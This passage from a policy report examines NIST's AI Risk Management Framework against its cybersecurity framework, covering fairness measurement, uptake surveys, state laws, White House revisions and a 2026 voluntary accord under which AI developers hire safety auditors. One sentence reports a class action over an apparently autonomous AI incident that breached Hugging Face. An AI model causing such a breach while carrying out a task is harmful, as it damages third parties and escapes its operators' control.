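The third step is the hard one. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the requirements. A system that makes no mistakes passes those 80 people. It is perfectly fair by one common measure, because it passes every qualified applicant, but unfair by another, because it passes 50 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women. It could equalise those rates only by making mistakes, such as rejecting ten qualified men and passing ten unqualified women. The company also has to decide who counts as qualified, and if it relies on its past hiring decisions, it may build old prejudices into the test.

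NIST does not choose between these measures. It warns that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and uses, and that a system with balanced predictions can still be unfair, for example if disabled people cannot use it. It points users to the AI RMF Playbook, an online companion released on the same day as version 1.0. The Playbook contains suggested actions, references and documentation advice for the subcategories. Organisations follow whichever suggestions suit them, so the company still chooses the measure and the size of gap it will accept.

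To manage remote access, the water utility could look up control AC-17 in NIST's catalogue and check its own practice against it. The screening company has a harder job because it can complete every step for MEASURE 2.11 and still not know whether a competent outsider would call its system fair.

### Results without agreed measures

In version 1.0 of the AI framework, NIST acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. It warns that metrics can be too simple, people can game them, and they can miss differences between groups. Laboratory results may not match what happens in use. A company that buys a model may not know how the developer tested it, and may measure risk differently from the developer. When AI takes over a human task, the company also needs to know how well people did it, which is hard to establish because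 AI does the work differently.

Some of this language seems to have come from industry. ITI had asked NIST to acknowledge the lack of "robust and verifiable measurement methods", and to state that an inability to measure a risk does not make the risk high. NIST accepted the point but added that it does not make the risk low either. A company could have used ITI's version to argue for releasing a system whose dangers nobody had learned to test. NIST also tells organisations to keep track of risks that have no metric yet (MEASURE 3.2).

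Elham Tabassi, head of NIST's trustworthy AI programme, told Congress in 2023 that there was less research on making AI systems fair than on making them safe and secure. In her testimony, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, she said existing methods concentrated on data and algorithms and overlooked human and institutional causes of bias. She called NIST's work on measurement vital but only a small portion of the research needed.

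AI standards were also immature, which Kerry gave as the reason version 1.0 cites only a few international standards. ITI warned that many subcategories might have no standard to cite, and asked for an online catalogue of references like the one NIST kept for cybersecurity. When ITI commented on NIST's second draft, the international standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, was still a final draft. It was expected to be published in January 2023, the same month as version 1.0.

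The CSF's main technique therefore did not transfer well. In 2013 NIST could collect what security specialists already agreed on and arrange it under five headings. For AI, it had to write many of the headings first and hope that standards would follow. The difference is easy to overstate, since the CSF's references did not guarantee results either, but they did give a utility's engineer or an insurer something definite to check.

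NIST published a Roadmap for filling the gaps. Among the priorities NIST lists are:

- aligning the framework with international standards, and publishing "crosswalks" that match its parts to theirs
- developing tests, benchmarks and standard methods for evaluating AI risks
- guidance on conflicts between the characteristics, and on how to set a reasonable risk tolerance
- case studies, and methods for measuring whether the framework works

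The first CSF had no way to measure whether it worked. In version 1.0 of the AI framework, NIST says it will look for ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems, and finding one would be an improvement on the CSF. But the Roadmap sets no deadlines, and NIST's part in the work depends partly on its resources.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

Grotto and Falco, in *Response to “Request for Information”*, thought Congress had given NIST a much broader job than before. Its earlier frameworks had mostly dealt with a single kind of digital risk, such as cybersecurity, but the AI framework would in effect have to cover digital risks in general.

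A company uses the CSF mainly to protect its own systems and services, but NIST wrote the AI RMF to also cover harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. NIST notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that a machine made the decision.

This weakens the commercial reason for using a voluntary framework. A firm that suffers a ransomware attack loses money, so it has some reason to prevent the next one without being forced, but an employer whose screening system wrongly rejects people may lose nothing unless someone sues or a newspaper finds out. Economists call such harms to others externalities, and they usually expect firms to spend too little on preventing them. The difference is again one of degree, since data breaches also hurt customers, and the Colonial Pipeline attack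 left drivers across a region short of fuel. But Colonial also had to shut its own pipeline, so it had a stronger reason to prevent the attack than the employer has to prevent wrongful rejections.

NIST tried to bring outsiders into the process. Under the Core, organisations collect feedback from people outside the development team and set up ways for affected communities to appeal. They also consult those communities when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (MEASURE 1.3). NIST does not prescribe that tolerance, so where no law or sector guideline applies, the organisation sets it, even for harm that falls entirely on other people. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives".

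### Too vague, or properly flexible?

Industry and academics most often complained that the first draft lacked detail. ITI did not think it was specific enough to put into practice, and called the planned companion guide as important as the framework. Barrett and colleagues wanted more detail in the functions, categories and subcategories. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, doubted that the approach would work without practical guidance. Kerry, an admirer, compared the finished Core to clues in a treasure hunt, from which each organisation has to piece together its own path.

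These critics were not asking for regulation. ITI wanted criteria for judging how risky a use of AI is, but did not want NIST to label particular uses "high-risk", as the EU was planning to do.

NIST meant the framework to be general. Its *Appendix D*, which lists the qualities NIST was aiming for, says the framework should offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches that would suit any AI technology and work under any country's laws. A hospital and a bank face different dangers, and the technology was changing quickly. NIST put practical suggestions in the Playbook, where it could revise them twice a year without reopening the framework. It promised a formal review of the framework itself only by 2028. Kerry added that binding law forces hard choices about whom to cover. The EU's negotiators were then stuck on how to define AI and what to do about general-purpose systems, and NIST did not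 have to settle either question in law.

The case for flexibility is stronger for AI than it was for cybersecurity. If NIST had endorsed one measure of fairness in 2023, companies might have adopted it in places where it did harm. But flexibility also means that an outsider learns very little from a company's statement that it uses the AI RMF. NIST wrote in the first draft that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, and it is hard to see how anyone could have, since it leaves so many of the measures to the user.

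## What has become of the AI framework, 2023 to 2026

There appears to be no official count of the organisations that use the AI RMF, and no study of whether using it makes AI systems safer. By contrast, GAO spent years asking agencies for figures on the CSF.

### Influence, which is less than use

The closest thing to a measure of the AI RMF's uptake comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by a Stanford University institute. In 2025, the institute and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders about what had influenced their organisations' decisions on responsible AI. The AI RMF was named by 33 per cent, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) by 36 per cent, the EU AI Act by 43 per cent, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by 60 per cent. Respondents came from several regions and industries, but none were from China. Stanford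 HAI introduces the survey without saying how many people answered, so it is hard to tell whether the three-point gap between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 is meaningful. The survey first offered these two as answers in 2025, so it does not yet show a trend for either.

"Influence" is also a weak test of whether an organisation follows the framework. A company that screens job applicants could copy NIST's seven characteristics into a policy and truthfully name the AI RMF as an influence, even if it never compared its results for men and women. Some 21 per cent of organisations named a US presidential order on AI as an influence, although President Trump had revoked the best-known one, Joe Biden's, early that year.

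Executives who do have a framework often doubt that it works. AAA-ICDR's *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the research institute of an American arbitration body, summarises a survey of 500 senior lawyers, technology leaders and other executives at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these organisations, 87 per cent had formal principles or policies for governing AI, but only 22 per cent said they worked effectively. Another 56 per cent said their structures were good but their execution was inconsistent. While 72 per cent applied their governance during development and testing, only 44 per cent did so when monitoring live systems and 4 per cent when retiring them.

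The AI RMF covers all of those stages and has a subcategory on phasing systems out safely. But AAA-ICDR asked about governance policies of every kind, so its figures cannot show whether organisations that followed NIST did better than the rest.

Evidence about harm is just as indirect. In Stanford HAI's survey, 25 per cent of organisations said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any AI incident stayed at 8 per cent, and among those that did, half had three to five, up from 30 per cent. These organisations may have been using more AI or have become better at noticing failures.

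### Routes to legal force

The CSF gained force through a presidential order, government contracts, state safe harbors and regulators that already had the necessary powers. In October 2023, Biden tried to use a presidential order and existing regulators to do the same for AI. His executive order directed the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal agencies, based partly on the AI RMF. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Agencies were then to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory.

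Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, whereas his own 2017 instruction to use the CSF had stayed in force under Biden. The budget office issued a replacement memorandum in April 2025 with its own minimum practices for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as testing before use and human oversight. A bipartisan Senate bill proposed in 2023 would have required agencies to use the AI RMF, but Congress did not pass it.

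States have gone further. Texas came closest to copying Ohio's safe harbor, in an AI act that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework, can escape liability for a violation it discovers through its own internal review. The incentive is probably weaker than Ohio's, because the Texas act mostly prohibits using AI with intent to cause particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Few companies expect to face such a claim, so few are likely to adopt a framework to defend against one.

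Colorado's legislature went further in 2024, passing an act that would have required companies using AI for decisions such as hiring or lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would have needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, and following either one could have helped them defend a case. This would have given the AI RMF a definite legal role as a guide to what reasonable care requires. But legislators postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 and then set about replacing it with a narrower law, so companies never had a settled deadline for building such a programme.

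California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on the largest developers of advanced AI. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, explain how the framework draws on national and international standards, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to use the AI RMF, and they still decide most of what they commit to. But they can now be fined for breaking those commitments, while the water utility could not be fined for missing its own Target Profile.

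These laws have opponents in Washington. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that in its July 2025 plan the White House proposed withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome AI regulations", but also said it should not interfere with "prudent laws". That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But he could not repeal a state statute by executive order, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that at the end of September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump still opposed.

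### The White House edits the framework

In the Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove the AI RMF's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. It gave this instruction in a passage on free speech, where it argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI and that the government should buy systems that reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the wider campaign against bias in AI, arguing that the government should not impose its own version of the truth.

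The effect of the revision depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. The clearest target is a category under Govern whose heading is about prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could delete that category and leave most of the Core unchanged. MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, contains none of the terms listed in the instruction, and discrimination law applies to employers whatever NIST publishes. A broader interpretation would require more changes, because NIST warns in its summary of version 1.0 that AI can worsen "inequitable" outcomes and names sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI.

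There is a reasonable case for some editing, because a voluntary framework needs users of every political persuasion, and language that half of them regard as partisan could put them off. NIST could have used public consultation to find out whether it did. For CSF 2.0, it requested information in February 2022, published a concept paper and a full draft in 2023, and released the final text in February 2024. It had dropped the privacy appendix from the first CSF because commenters objected. This time the White House chose the deletions, which is awkward for NIST because its reputation as an unbiased source was a reason for giving it the work in 2013.

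The revision has been slow as well. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed it among the tasks the Action Plan had given the agency. In August, more than a year after the instruction, NIST still described a revised version as "in progress" on its website, above the text of version 1.0.

A new text could also change the effect of state law. The Texas defence refers to the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, so if NIST revises the profile too, what a company must do to qualify for the defence will change without a vote by the Texas legislature.

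### New profiles around an old core

NIST has mostly updated its guidance by adding profiles. It published the generative AI profile in July 2024, as Biden's order had required. The profile lists 12 risks and about 200 actions for managing them. One risk concerns the integrity of information, including the spread of false claims, so the Action Plan's instruction on misinformation could affect the profile more than much of the original framework.

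The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 applies CSF 2.0, rather than the AI RMF, to three jobs: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. This work is easier for NIST because AI systems run on computers and networks for which security standards already exist. A company can look up how to control access to a model, much as a water utility can look up how to secure remote access.

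In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for an AI RMF profile on critical infrastructure. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an unofficial reference site, dates the note to April 7. A concept note is an early proposal, so operators of power grids and pipelines do not yet have a finished profile.

According to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

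Profiles cannot create agreement that does not exist yet. In a keynote for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff said that AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, arrived in 2024 and 2025. When NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, there were no consensus standards for them.

### A few companies that move fast

The analogy with cybersecurity is weakest for the developers of the most advanced models. There are few of them, they change their systems within months, and their failures could harm people far beyond their customers.

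Voluntary commitments by the leading AI developers should be easier to monitor than use of the CSF, because there are only a few such developers, while agencies trying to count CSF users faced thousands of firms in each sector. A government can gather most of the leading developers in one room, as Trump did on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord with him. They agreed to put internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to test whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

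The accord had no dates at first. In early December the companies agreed some with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
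| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for those safeguards into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

This is more specific than anything a company commits to by using the AI RMF, and anyone can check in January whether all six have hired an auditor. It is also quick, with the first deadlines three months after the signing, while NIST took 18 months to produce version 1.0.

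Supporters of the accord see this as the right way to govern a technology that outsiders struggle to understand. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it was very hard for somebody from outside to get into them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing advanced AI remained open.

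Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach. Duball quotes him as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from unsafe decisions. NIST acknowledged this problem of harm to outsiders in 2023, and a recent case suggests that it is serious. In September 2026 OpenAI was facing a class action over a breach at Hugging Face, another company. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse OpenAI. Duball also cites a New York Times report that, months earlier, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models.

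Lawsuits may give developers some of the incentive that a voluntary accord does not provide, but they come after the harm, and the law is unsettled. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm caused by chatbots.

The speed of model releases makes the companies' promises harder to check. Stan notes that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could release a new model before anyone has reported on the old one. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards are internal, and if each company writes its own, the auditor will check the company against a target it set for itself, as with a CSF Profile. Six companies could agree on a common test far more easily than thousands of utilities could, but leading developers had not done so by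 the time of Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Almost all of them published results on the same capability tests, but most entries in the report's table of shared safety and responsibility tests were blank.

How much an auditor can see and say matters as much as the date. Anthropic allows independent evaluations of its models, but Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. Even a generous arrangement depends on the company continuing to offer it.

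On balance, these facts make voluntary guidance easier to introduce for advanced developers and harder to rely on. With so few companies, the government can see who has broken a promise, but one company that does so matters far more than one careless water utility, and the damage may be done before the next audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The task force has since taken a sterner tone, telling developers in October to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".
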